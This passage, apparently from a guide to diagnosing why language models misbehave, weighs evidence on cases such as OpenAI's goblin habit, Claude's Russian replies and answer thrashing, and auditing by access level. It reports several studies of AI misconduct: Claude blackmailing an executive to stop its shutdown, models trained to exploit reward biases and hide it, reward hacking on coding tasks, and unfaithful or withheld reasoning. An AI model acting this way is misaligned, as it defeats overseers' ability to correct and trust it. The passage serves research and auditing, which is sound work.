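Nerdy replies therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other replies. OpenAI saw this as evidence against a broad internet trend, which should have spread goblins more evenly. That seems right, but the ratio does not measure the effect of the Nerdy prompt, because users chose the personality, and people who choose "Nerdy" may talk more about fantasy games. The prompt might also have drawn out imagery the model had already learned from programmers' writing. A commenter on the forum post *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* quoted an old Unix manual in which a gnome inside the system collects whatever the user types.

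OpenAI then examined the rewards by using Codex to compare replies from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with replies to the same task that did not. The reward that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It gave higher scores to the replies with those words in 76.2% of the datasets.

OpenAI did not publish the number of datasets, but a result of 76.2% requires at least 21. A reward unrelated to creature words would favour them in 16 or more of 21 datasets about 1.3% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation, though less unlikely if OpenAI checked dozens of rewards and reported the one that stood out. A greater weakness is that replies that mentioned goblins were probably more playful throughout, so the reward may have favoured the playfulness and not the word. OpenAI could have checked this by replacing only the word "goblin" in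 each reply with a plain word and scoring both versions.

The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so it did not directly explain goblins in other conversations. OpenAI tracked goblin mentions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt, though from a much lower base without it. This is strong evidence that the prompt was not the whole cause, because the model was changing even when the prompt was absent.

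Finally, OpenAI searched the examples it had used to fine-tune GPT-5.5 and found many that contained "goblin" or "gremlin". It also found mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, even when GPT-5.4's Nerdy replies were excluded.

An ACH matrix of these results would look like this:

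| Evidence | Internet trend | Nerdy prompt alone | Fine-tuning examples alone | Nerdy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nerdy gave two thirds of the mentions | Counts against | Fits | Fits if the examples were in a nerdy style | Fits |
| The Nerdy reward scored creature replies higher | Unexplained | Unexplained | Unexplained | Fits |
| Mentions rose during training with and without the prompt | Counts against | Counts against | Fits | Fits |
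| GPT-5.5 used more goblins with no Nerdy personality | Fits | Counts against | Fits | Fits if the habit spread |

Only the reward audit separates the last two columns. It shows that the incentive existed, but not how much of the habit it caused. The next test would be to repeat part of the training without the Nerdy reward, but OpenAI did not report doing this. It both removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, so a drop in mentions of goblins would not show which change was responsible, as with the GPT-4o rollback.

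The role of fine-tuning data is the least certain part of the account. OpenAI describes a loop in which training rewards a playful style, some of the rewarded replies contain goblins, and fine-tuning on those replies makes goblins more common still. OpenAI found goblins in the fine-tuning examples, but did not say how many there were, how many were in earlier models' examples, or whether they came from rewarded Nerdy replies. Rewards can also spread a habit directly, because the same weights produce replies with and without the Nerdy prompt. If OpenAI's tracking covered a single run of reinforcement learning, goblins were spreading before OpenAI could have reused any replies as examples, and the loop would explain only part of the increase.

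Figures from live use show a less even spread. According to PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from*, mentions of goblins rose between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 by 3,881% in the Nerdy personality, 737% in Quirky and 265% in Friendly, but fell in Efficient and Professional. This doesn't contradict the training result, since the two releases differ in more than one reward, and a prompt that asks for a professional tone presumably discourages goblins. But it does suggest that the prompt still affected how often the habit appeared.

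OpenAI had begun training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause. The new model still had the habit when it reached Codex, so the company added an instruction, quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, never to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The prompt suppressed a habit that remained in the weights, as with Grok 4's searches for Elon Musk's opinions. OpenAI also published a command that lets Codex users remove the instruction, so anyone could run that ablation.

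*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* reached a different conclusion shortly before OpenAI published its explanation. It put short questions to five GPT models, ten times each, with and without the Codex prompt, and took the scarcity of goblins in the answers as evidence against an effect of training on human feedback. GPT-5.5, for example, answered "giraffe" every time it was asked for a creature beginning with G. But the habit appeared as passing metaphors in longer replies, so one-word answers were unlikely to reveal it whatever its cause. A habit that appeared in one reply in 50 would be missing from a batch of ten about 82% of the time. Some of the guesses that *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* collected were closer, including one that a couple of human raters had really liked goblin imagery. That guess also attributes the habit to reward, although OpenAI traced it to the personality reward.

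### Faults that leave a mark in the data

An unusual error can be enough to identify its source, whereas a common word such as "goblin" could have come from almost anywhere. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic found that early versions sometimes answered English messages in another language. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives an example in which someone wrote in English about drinking vodka at 3 a.m. and being unable to sleep, and the model replied in Russian.

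The model still answered in Russian after researchers changed vodka, the obvious trigger, to champagne. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) used tools that turn a model's internal numbers into text. The next section examines these tools. In five conversations, with replies in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, the tools' output suggested that the model had settled on the user's supposed native language well before it replied.

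The researchers guessed that some fine-tuning examples were malformed, with prompts translated into English but replies left in the original language. Such examples would teach a model to infer a writer's "real" language and answer in it. The researchers later found matching examples in the training data. This is good evidence for a training-data cause because the guess was specific and came before the discovery. A reward explanation would need a scoring rule that happened to favour Russian answers to English messages from people who sounded Russian.

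But finding the examples did not show how much they contributed. The paper says only that they corroborated the hypothesis, whereas Anthropic's shorter summary, *Natural language autoencoders*, says they caused the behaviour. Neither source reports how many bad examples there were or what happened when Anthropic trained a model without them.

An invented name can be even more useful for telling the two causes apart. In 2024, researchers published a study that used a fictional company, Jones Foods, whose instructions told Claude to play down animal welfare. An early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 sometimes cited those instructions when nobody had given them. Anthropic believes the cause was training on the many transcripts released with the study. Rewards could have made such replies more common, but they could hardly have led the model to invent the same company by chance.

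Early versions of Opus 4.6 occasionally did the same, though they refused to follow the imaginary instructions. The behaviour became much rarer in the final version even though Anthropic had not tried to fix it. If the company had deleted the transcripts halfway through, it might have credited the deletion with the improvement.

Opus 4.6 also had a fault that belongs partly to both families. During training, it sometimes worked out the right answer to a mathematics problem but kept writing a different one, a behavior Anthropic calls "answer thrashing". In one problem, the correct area of a triangle was 24. The model calculated 24 several times, remarked in its output that it kept writing 48 by accident, and finally answered 48. The answer key used to assign rewards wrongly listed 48, so the model had earned a higher reward for the wrong answer.

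The wrong answer key is a reward explanation, because the error acted through the score. But fixing it means correcting an entry in a dataset, and an investigator who checked only the scoring program would have found it working properly. Anthropic often saw thrashing on problems with wrong answer keys, and its tools for reading the model's internals suggested that the model had memorised the answer 48. Anthropic did not publish the rate of thrashing on problems with correct keys, which would show how much of the behaviour the bad keys explain. It saw no such distress in ordinary trial use.

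A search can also fail because the investigator looks in the wrong place. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 in which researchers had planted the cause of bad behaviour. They trained it on documents about a fictitious Oxford study that listed 52 supposed biases in the models that assign rewards, such as a fondness for chocolate in recipes. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then taught it to exploit 47 of them and conceal this. AI agents investigated the model, some with access to its training data. Agents that could search only the pretraining documents did better than agents that could also search the fine-tuning and reinforcement-learning data. The agents seemed to assume that bad behaviour comes from the later stages of training, so they mostly searched that data when they could and missed the Oxford documents.

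### Changing one feature of the examples

When an investigator can retrain the model, the best comparison changes a single feature of the training data. Jan Betley and colleagues did this in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding exchanges in which the assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't tell the user. On eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, sometimes saying that AI should enslave humans.

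The result alone could have meant that any fine-tuning on code damages a model's good behaviour, so the researchers trained models on control datasets. A model trained on secure code gave no harmful answers, which ruled that out. Another control kept the insecure code but changed the users' requests to say they needed it for a computer-security class. That model almost never gave harmful answers either, so the behaviour depended on the combination of insecure code and a user who had not asked for it. The original model may have learned to act like someone who deceives people, but the controls do not prove this.

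Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues soon reproduced the effect with different data in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They used bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. Up to 40% of their models' answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared in models with only half a billion weights.

Rewards can produce the same symptom. In 2025, OpenAI researchers found that a reasoning model became broadly misaligned when they used reinforcement learning to reward wrong answers. Later that year, Anthropic researchers reported that a model which learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning began to misbehave in other ways. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable prevented most of the wider misbehaviour, although the model still cheated. This resembles the security-class control, with rewards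 in place of examples. Broad misbehaviour after training is therefore weak evidence for either kind of cause, and an investigator needs the training records to tell them apart.

### Misaimed rewards or stories about AI

Anthropic faced this choice over one of its best-known test results. *Agentic misalignment* describes a simulation in which Claude read a company's emails and learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the AI down at 5 p.m. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. The researchers tested 16 models from several makers in such scenarios and found similar misbehaviour among them. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in up to 96% of runs.

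Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* sets out two main hypotheses for the model's blackmail behaviour. Misaimed rewards later in training might have accidentally encouraged it, or it might have come from the pretrained model and later training had failed to discourage it. Anthropic now thinks the pretrained model was largely responsible. At the time of Claude 4, nearly all of Anthropic's safety training consisted of ordinary chats, whereas the blackmail scenario required the model to act by itself with tools.

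In the longer account, Kutasov and colleagues consider two possible reward causes: the training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless, and the training meant to improve abilities such as coding. They offer several pieces of evidence against both.

The most direct test was a small-scale version of the later training, on a model the size of Claude Haiku. If the safety rewards had encouraged blackmail, misbehaviour should have increased as training went on. Instead it fell slightly and then levelled off. This run concentrated on safety data, and a later set of reinforcement-learning runs also used environments aimed at harmlessness. Together, these runs are good evidence against a fault in the safety rewards. They are much weaker evidence against a fault in the training for coding and other abilities, because they mostly left that training out.

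The researchers also changed the AI's name in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI had a randomly chosen name instead of "Claude". If later training had taught the Claude character to misbehave, one would expect the model to behave worse under the name Claude. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the model treats the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and falls back on how AIs behave in fiction. Misbehaviour was still quite common under the name Claude, so the safety training had only partly covered the situation.

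To test whether science fiction caused the blackmail, researchers trained models on invented stories in which an AI behaves well, none of them specifically about blackmail. A large set of these stories, combined with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. This shows that pretraining-style text can change the behaviour, but not that science fiction caused it, because the new stories might offset a tendency that came from somewhere else. A more direct test would remove stories about hostile AIs from the pretraining data and train again, which would cost far more.

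Another experiment, like Betley's controls, kept the action the same and changed the words around it. The researchers trained Sonnet 4 on examples in which the assistant turned down opportunities to misbehave, much like those in the tests. This reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the assistant's ethical reasons for refusing, the rate fell to about 3%. Counting only the good and bad actions in the training data would have given both sets of examples the same score.

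Even if the rewards did not teach Claude to blackmail anyone, they were probably too inaccurate to train the tendency away. The researchers also tried selecting examples with the preference model, which scored replies in Anthropic's reinforcement learning. This worked even worse than having another model remove the examples in which the assistant misbehaved, and they concluded that the preference model of the time was a poor judge of good behaviour in these situations. An ACH matrix with a single "reward" column would hide the difference between a reward that encourages blackmail and one that fails to penalise it. The first should make blackmail more common during reinforcement learning, while the second should leave it near its starting level, which is roughly what happened in the small training run.

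## The model's own account and readings of its internals

Retraining a model or searching its training data takes records that outsiders rarely see. Investigators often try something quicker and ask the model why it acted as it did, or read the reasoning that many models write before they answer. Developers, and anyone who can download a model's weights, can also use tools that turn the numbers inside a running model into words. In an ACH matrix, the model's account and the readings of its internals are each one more row, weighted by its likelihood ratio, even though both seem to reveal the cause directly.

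Suppose the shop asks its chatbot why it promised a refund, and the bot replies that its instructions allow refunds within 60 days. This reply supports the prompt explanation only if the bot would be less likely to give it when the prompt was not the cause. The bot might well give it either way, because a shop's policy is the natural reason to cite for any promise.

### Measuring what an explanation is worth

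Karvonen's team, which built the CHIVE system for testing prompt edits, measured both probabilities for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B. The researchers added a cue to each prompt. In moral dilemmas from Reddit, the cue was the user's own opinion, and in multiple-choice exam questions it was a hint, such as an answer that a professor supposedly favoured. They sampled each question ten times with the cue and ten times without. For each type of cue, this gave 150 cases in which the cue had changed the answer and 150 in which it had made little difference. Qwen's answer agreed with the cue in all of these cases. The researchers then asked Qwen to explain its answer, and another model judged whether the explanation attributed the answer to the cue. They also showed Claude Opus 4.8 the same conversations and asked it to explain Qwen's answers.

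| Who explained | Type of cue | Blamed the cue when it mattered | Blamed the cue when it did not | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | User's opinion | 0% | 0% | None |
| Qwen | Hint | 38% | 3% | About 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | User's opinion | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Hint | 91% | 36% | 2.5 |
| Qwen after training | User's opinion | 61% | 31% | 2 |
| Qwen after training | Hint | 70% | 29% | 2.4 |

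When Qwen blamed a hint, that was strong evidence that the hint was at fault, although the 3% false-alarm rate rests on only four or five cases. When Qwen did not blame the hint, that was weak evidence that the hint was harmless, with a likelihood ratio of 0.62 to 0.97. Qwen never blamed the user's opinion and Opus always did, so neither model's account was evidence of whether the opinion mattered. Opus would still appear to detect the opinion's influence perfectly in a test that included only cases where the opinion mattered.

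The last two rows show Qwen after the researchers had trained it on explanations from CHIVE's experiments. It named hints as the cause more often, but it also did so when they were not the cause, so each such claim was weaker evidence than before.

The wording of the question matters too. A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, almost never attributed its answer to the cue when the researchers asked an open question. When they asked whether removing the cue would change its answer, it said yes in at least 99% of cases of both kinds. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that explanations can differ from one run to the next, so an investigator should ask many times and count the answers.

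A company could measure these ratios for its own chatbot by collecting past failures whose causes it has already established by prompt ablation and asking the chatbot to explain each one. It would then count how often the chatbot names a particular cause when that cause was responsible, and how often it names that cause when something else was.

### Reasoning that leaves out the cause

Reasoning text may justify an answer the model already leaned towards, as a later explanation can, even though the model writes it first and it can shape the answer. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, tested for this with 4,834 pairs of reversed questions, such as whether one place is south of another and whether the second is south of the first. Asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina,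 Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash said no in 198 of 200 replies, reasoning correctly that a place in the northern hemisphere cannot be south of one in the southern. Asked the reverse, it wrongly said no in 126 of 200 replies, and in one of these it argued that such a comparison means little between continents. Each argument looks sensible alone, but together they suggest that the model leaned towards "no" and found reasons afterwards.

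Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair only if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 points and the errors followed its general leaning on that type of question. Among 15 models, GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, 13.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had 7 such pairs and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a short reasoning allowance, had 2. The test catches only omissions that produce a contradiction, so these low rates don't mean that reasoning text is nearly always complete. The researchers also concede that the order of the words may change which facts a model recalls, in which case the reasoning would accurately record bad recall. As evidence against this, they found signs of the leaning in the models' internals before the reasoning began.

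An experiment can reveal a cause that a model's account omits, even when the account contains no contradiction. Karvonen and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B to pick two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 replies, and its reasoning attributed this to the show's popularity. When the researchers moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, Qwen chose it in only 4 of 30 replies. The show's popularity hadn't changed, so its position on the list mattered far more.

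Reasoning text can still reveal things that the reply leaves out. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) gave six models 100 mildly questionable requests and told them to leave ethical concerns out of their reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, the only model that showed its reasoning in full, raised an ethical concern and set it aside in 83 of the 100 cases, while its replies simply appeared to comply. Some models show an investigator much less of their reasoning. When Jalal-Kamali pressed the models to show the reasoning behind an answer, GPT-5 answered but withheld its reasoning in 99 of 100 cases, which the other five models never did.

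### Asking what the model would do

An investigator may also ask the chatbot how often it would fail in the same way, to learn whether the failure is typical. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compared such answers with the measured behaviour of 12 models on nine tests. One test measured, for each school subject, how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and measured rates, where 1 would be a perfect ranking and 0 no relation.

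| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, about "capable AI agents in general", after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models, each about itself, after seeing the questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

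The gap between 0.24 and 0.28 could be chance, but the models plainly gained nothing from being asked about themselves. The larger models did no better than the small ones. Asking about "you" instead of AI agents in general clearly lowered the predicted rates of harmful behaviour, by 15 percentage points. A chatbot's assurance that it would never promise a forbidden refund is therefore almost no evidence, since a chatbot that often promises such refunds would probably give the same assurance.

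Models also have trouble naming the change that would have altered their answer. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, had seven models make yes-or-no predictions, such as whether someone of a given age and education earns more than $50,000. They asked each model to alter the case so that it would have answered differently, and tested the altered case in a fresh conversation. On the income question, 97% of the alterations worked, but the models often changed far more than they needed to. To turn a cheap house into an expensive one, OpenAI's o3 set every feature, including size, to the maximum allowed 46% of the time. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, only 36% of the alterations on the income question succeeded.

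If the shop bot's explanation is that it would have refused the refund without a certain line in its prompt, the engineer knows which line to test first, but still has to delete it and sample again to check.

### Where explanations do help

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, make the best case for self-explanations. They asked 18 models to judge cases described by a few facts, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and to explain each judgement. Other models then predicted how the first model would judge a similar case, with and without its explanation. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

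Gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the share of the predictors' errors that an explanation removes. If they were right 70% of the time without an explanation and 79% with it, the gain would be 9 ÷ 30, or 30%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. But 5 to 15% of explanations were bad enough that every predictor got the new case wrong. In one example, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women and said its principle was not to intervene, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the men and the women.

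When the researchers replaced each explanation with one from another developer's model that had given the same answer, the gain was still roughly nine tenths as large, so much of it did not come from the model's knowledge of itself. The model's own explanations did better by 1.7 to 4.3 points.

This modest benefit may disappear for the odd failures that people investigate. Karvonen and colleagues gave five predictors explanations written by two untrained Qwen models, and none of the predictors got better at predicting the effect of prompt edits. The researchers suggest that the kind of task explains the difference. A judgement about a patient usually depends on one of a few listed facts, which a sensible explanation is likely to mention, whereas an odd mistake in a long conversation could come from almost any phrase in it. A false promise from a shop's chatbot is much more like the second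 case.

The same disagreement appears in research on privileged access, meaning a model's knowledge of its own workings that an outside observer lacks. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained several models to describe what features inside Llama-3.1-8B respond to. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76 out of 100 against reference descriptions, and Qwen3-8B scored 70. Llama-3-8B, a close relative of Llama-3.1-8B, scored 77, so similar internals seem to help as much as being the same model.

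CHIVE instead tested whether models could identify causes. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how prompt edits would change a model's behaviour, using about 24,000 examples each time. They trained each model once on its own behaviour and once on the other's. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, and both came close to Claude Opus 4.8, which simply read the conversation. The researchers are unsure why Li and colleagues found an advantage for self-trained models with the same pair on a narrower task. The effect may be fragile, or it may need more data to appear on varied tasks. For now, an investigator has little reason to prefer a model's account of its own failure to one from another capable model.

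### Reading activations

A language model turns its input into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer until it predicts the next word. Researchers use three main kinds of tool to turn activations into something readable:

- A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation into a small number of features from a large learned dictionary. Another model labels each feature by looking at the texts that make it strongest.
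- A natural-language autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the model. One describes an activation in words and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards the pair for an accurate copy.
- An activation oracle is a language model trained to take an activation as input and answer questions about it, such as what the model believes about the user.

A fluent description of an activation can be wrong. A natural-language autoencoder is trained to reconstruct activations accurately, and a false description can serve that purpose if the second copy of the model learns to decode it. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested this on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers started one autoencoder on sensible descriptions of texts and another on deliberately false ones. After training, the first recovered 70% of the variation in the activations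 and the second 68%. Claude judged only 0.7% of the second autoencoder's statements to be true of the text, compared with 7.6% of the first's.

Anthropic's tool for Claude Opus 4.6 is better. 64% of its claims about a text's theme were correct, but only 24% of its claims about details were. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who built it, advise reading its output for themes and trusting claims that recur across neighbouring words.

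Karvonen and colleagues tested whether such tools help explain real failures. They gave a predictor model a conversation with Gemma-3-27B and a proposed edit to the prompt, and asked how likely the edit was to change Gemma's behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. Some predictors could consult one of the tools up to five times. The scores below are the chance that the predictor rates a randomly chosen edit that had this effect above a randomly chosen one that did not, so random guessing would score 0.5.

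| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two tools made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve each tool's prompts and settings, but this produced no gain.

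The tools usually picked up both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never a link between them. The natural-language autoencoder's output included an explicit claim that one caused the other for 3 of the 479 working edits the researchers checked. Looser hints of a link appeared for 47% of edits that worked and 30% of those that did not, a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. This ratio overstates the hints' value because they mostly repeated information already available to the predictor in the conversation. Adding them to the predictor's judgement raised the score by 0.001. The conversation and the tool's reading are therefore not independent evidence and should share one row of the matrix.

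The autoencoder's descriptions helped the predictor in some cases and misled it in others. When Gemma wrongly explained the decompiled code, the descriptions didn't mention decompilers, so the predictor correctly expected the error to persist without that context. When Gemma looked up the streamer "xqc", the descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and the predictor wrongly dismissed the real cause, a default value in another tool.

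The same kinds of tool have worked well on models that researchers fine-tuned to hide a quirk, which the next section covers. Karvonen and colleagues think those cases are easier because the quirk shows up as a concept absent from the conversation, such as a secret word the model has learned not to reveal. In an ordinary failure, the cause is usually in the prompt, among many other things that might have been the cause.

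The researchers also say that anyone who can run the model could answer their test questions by making the edit, without a tool. Tools matter most where no clean edit exists, for example when a model may have suspected a test without mentioning it. They take their result as a bad sign for those harder cases, not as a direct measurement of them. They add that tools examining the weights, or better ways of using the same activations, might do better.

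### Guessing the cause without the tools

Supporters of these tools often defend them as a source of hypotheses rather than proof. Karvonen and colleagues tested this defence on four causes that Anthropic's autoencoder had found. Two were the malformed examples behind the Russian replies and the wrong answer key behind the "answer thrashing". In the other two cases, a model ignored a faulty calculator because it had already worked out the answer, and a model chose a rhyme before starting the line. The researchers described only the behaviour to Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, whose training ended before Anthropic published the causes, and asked ten times for five possible explanations.

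The published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time for every model and behaviour. For the Russian replies, Opus 4.1 named it first in nine of ten attempts and Opus 4.5 in three. The test was small, and the researchers knew the answers when they wrote the descriptions, which may have steered the guesses. Even so, it suggests an easy way to do the first step of ACH, listing possible explanations, which people do badly. Choosing among the guesses still requires a test, such as Anthropic's search of the training data in the Russian case.

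### Changing the internals instead of reading them

A reading can show that a signal is present in the model without showing that it affects the model's behaviour. Researchers can test this by changing the activation and seeing whether the behaviour changes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this while Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The autoencoder's description suggested that the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit". They rewrote the description to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then usually ended the line with "mouse" or "house", but the method worked only about half the time and some results were garbled.

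Jalal-Kamali ran a fuller experiment on Llama-3.3-70B. Given 100 requests with a slightly unkind or awkward premise, the model answered 58 and "derailed" on the other 42, meaning it asked a clarifying question instead. A simple classifier could predict which it would do from its activations just before each reply began, with 87% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. However, a classifier using the activations of a much smaller Llama model, which had written none of the replies, reached 72%. Vague requests invite clarifying questions, and any competent model can detect that a request is vague. The first classifier's accuracy therefore didn't show that the signal it used caused the derailing.

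To test that, Jalal-Kamali averaged the activations for the derailed requests, subtracted the average for the rest, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction, v, a fixed pattern across the model's 8,192 numbers. Removing it from an activation h means subtracting however much of the pattern h contains:

h → h − (h · v)v

Jalal-Kamali worked out the direction from half the requests, removed it at every layer while the model answered the other half, and then swapped the halves. As a control, Jalal-Kamali also removed a random direction of the same length.

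| Derailed replies out of 50 | Nothing removed | Fitted direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 21 | 9 | 19 |
| Second half | 23 | 5 | 23 |

The random direction served as a control because any interference might have disrupted the model. Removing it changed the wording of more than 40 of the 50 replies in each half but hardly affected how many derailed. In the second half, removing the fitted direction turned 18 derailed replies into answers and no answers into derailed replies. If the fitted direction had no influence, a result this lopsided would occur by chance about once in 130,000 tries. Adding the fitted direction raised the derailing rate to 86%. The 9 and 5 replies that still derailed after its removal show that something else also contributes.

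Removing the pattern gives far stronger evidence than a reading does, but for a narrower claim. It shows that most of the behaviour depends on this pattern in one model on 100 similar requests. It does not show how the pattern arose, since either fine-tuning examples full of clarifying questions or a reward that favoured them could have produced it. A developer with saved checkpoints could repeat the removal on each one to see when the pattern began to affect the behaviour.

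## What outsiders can establish with API access and with open weights

Removing a pattern from a model's activations, as Jalal-Kamali did, requires the model's weights, which most people investigating a chatbot's failure don't have. A customer who receives a false promise of a refund has only the chat window. The shop has its system prompt and conversation logs, but it probably rents the model through an application programming interface (API), a service that lets a program send text to a model and read the replies. The model's maker usually keeps the training records to itself, so the customer, the shop and the maker can each rule out different causes.

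### Six levels of access

Auditors usually distinguish between black-box and white-box access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines black-box access as sending inputs and reading outputs, and white-box access as full access to weights, architecture and activations. It adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, source code, documentation and logs. These categories are too broad for choosing among possible causes of a failure, so the table splits them into six levels. Token probabilities are the probabilities the model gave to each candidate for the next token (a word or word fragment).

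| Access | Can separate | Cannot separate |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer app | The user's own text from everything else | System prompt, weights and serving faults from one another |
| API | The operator's system prompt from the rest, for someone who has that prompt | Weights from serving faults |
| API with token probabilities and dated snapshots | A real change from a mere rise in complaints; a new snapshot from a new prompt | New weights from a new serving set-up released with them |
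| Open weights | Weights from the vendor's serving; pretraining from later training, if the maker also publishes the pretrained model | Training examples from rewards |
| Open weights and open training data | Training examples from rewards, by changing one and retraining | Causes that exist only in another company's product |
| The developer's own records | All four families, if the records are complete | Changes that the developer made together and never tested apart |

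A higher level of access does not always include everything available at the lower ones. For example, a researcher with open weights lacks the logs that the shop has, though the shop lacks the weights. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) illustrates this with an invented case in which an AI assistant at a financial firm begins steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm can show that a suspicious document in the assistant's database does not reproduce the behaviour by itself. The model's maker can link the behaviour to poisoned fine-tuning examples. A regulator who sees only the outputs can show that the pattern exists, but can't tell whether it comes from the model or from its input. The regulator then learns that the maker has already updated the model.

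Dehghantanha and Homayoun also rank evidence by how quickly it disappears. The exact text the model received is lost after the request unless someone logs it, while weights and training data last. But the model's developer usually keeps the lasting evidence, so the people a failure harms first seldom have the evidence that would best explain it. They can at least save what passes through their own computers, as an outside user did with the Claude Code logs in the case covered in the next section.

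### Has the model behind the API changed?

With API access, an investigator can run the prompt ablations described earlier. If these rule out the prompt, the cause could still be the weights or the serving system. The investigator cannot change either one alone because the provider supplies both through the same API.

An outsider can still test whether two endpoints behave alike, or whether one endpoint behaves as it did last month. Several companies may offer the same open-weight model, and some round its weights to save money, a practice called quantisation. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test for such differences that needs only the replies:

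1. Choose some prompts. They used 25 snippets from Wikipedia and asked for a continuation of up to 50 tokens.
2. Collect about 10 replies to each prompt from the endpoint and 10 from a reference, such as the published weights running on the investigator's own computer. That gives 250 replies from each.
3. Take two replies to the same prompt and count the positions at which they have the same token. This is their similarity.
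4. Average the similarity over pairs from the reference (A), pairs from the endpoint (B), and pairs with one reply from each (C). Then calculate D = A + B − 2C.
5. Draw two new samples from the reference alone, calculate D again, and repeat this about 1,000 times to see how large D becomes by chance.
6. If the original D is larger than 95% of these chance values, conclude that the endpoint differs from the reference.

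Suppose two replies from the reference match at 12 positions on average, two replies from the endpoint match at 18, and one reply from each match at 11. Then D = 12 + 18 − 2 × 11 = 8. If the endpoint served the same model in the same way, all three averages would be about 12 and D would be close to zero. Statisticians call D an estimate of the maximum mean discrepancy.

Gao and colleagues tried this on models that they had quantised or altered to add a hidden statistical mark to their text. With 10 replies per prompt, the test detected a median of 77.4% of the differences at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The likelihood ratio for a positive result is therefore 0.774 ÷ 0.05, or about 15. For a negative result it is 0.226 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.24, so a negative result cuts the odds of a difference to about a quarter of what they were. The test was much worse at detecting mild quantisation, from 32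 to 16 bits per number.

"Model Equality Testing" (2024) reports tests, run that summer, of 31 endpoints where nine companies offered four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven (35%) differed from both the full-precision and the 16-bit versions of Meta's published weights, some by as much as if the company had substituted a different model. All of Together AI's endpoints passed. The paper discloses that Percy Liang, a co-author, co-founded that company. The test's code is public so that others can repeat it.

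A positive result does not identify the cause, because quantisation, a watermark, extra fine-tuning or a faulty setting could each raise D. The test can also miss faults that affect few requests. When Anthropic's system was misrouting 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, a sample of 250 independent replies would have contained about two from the wrong servers.

### Cheaper tests and tests of identity

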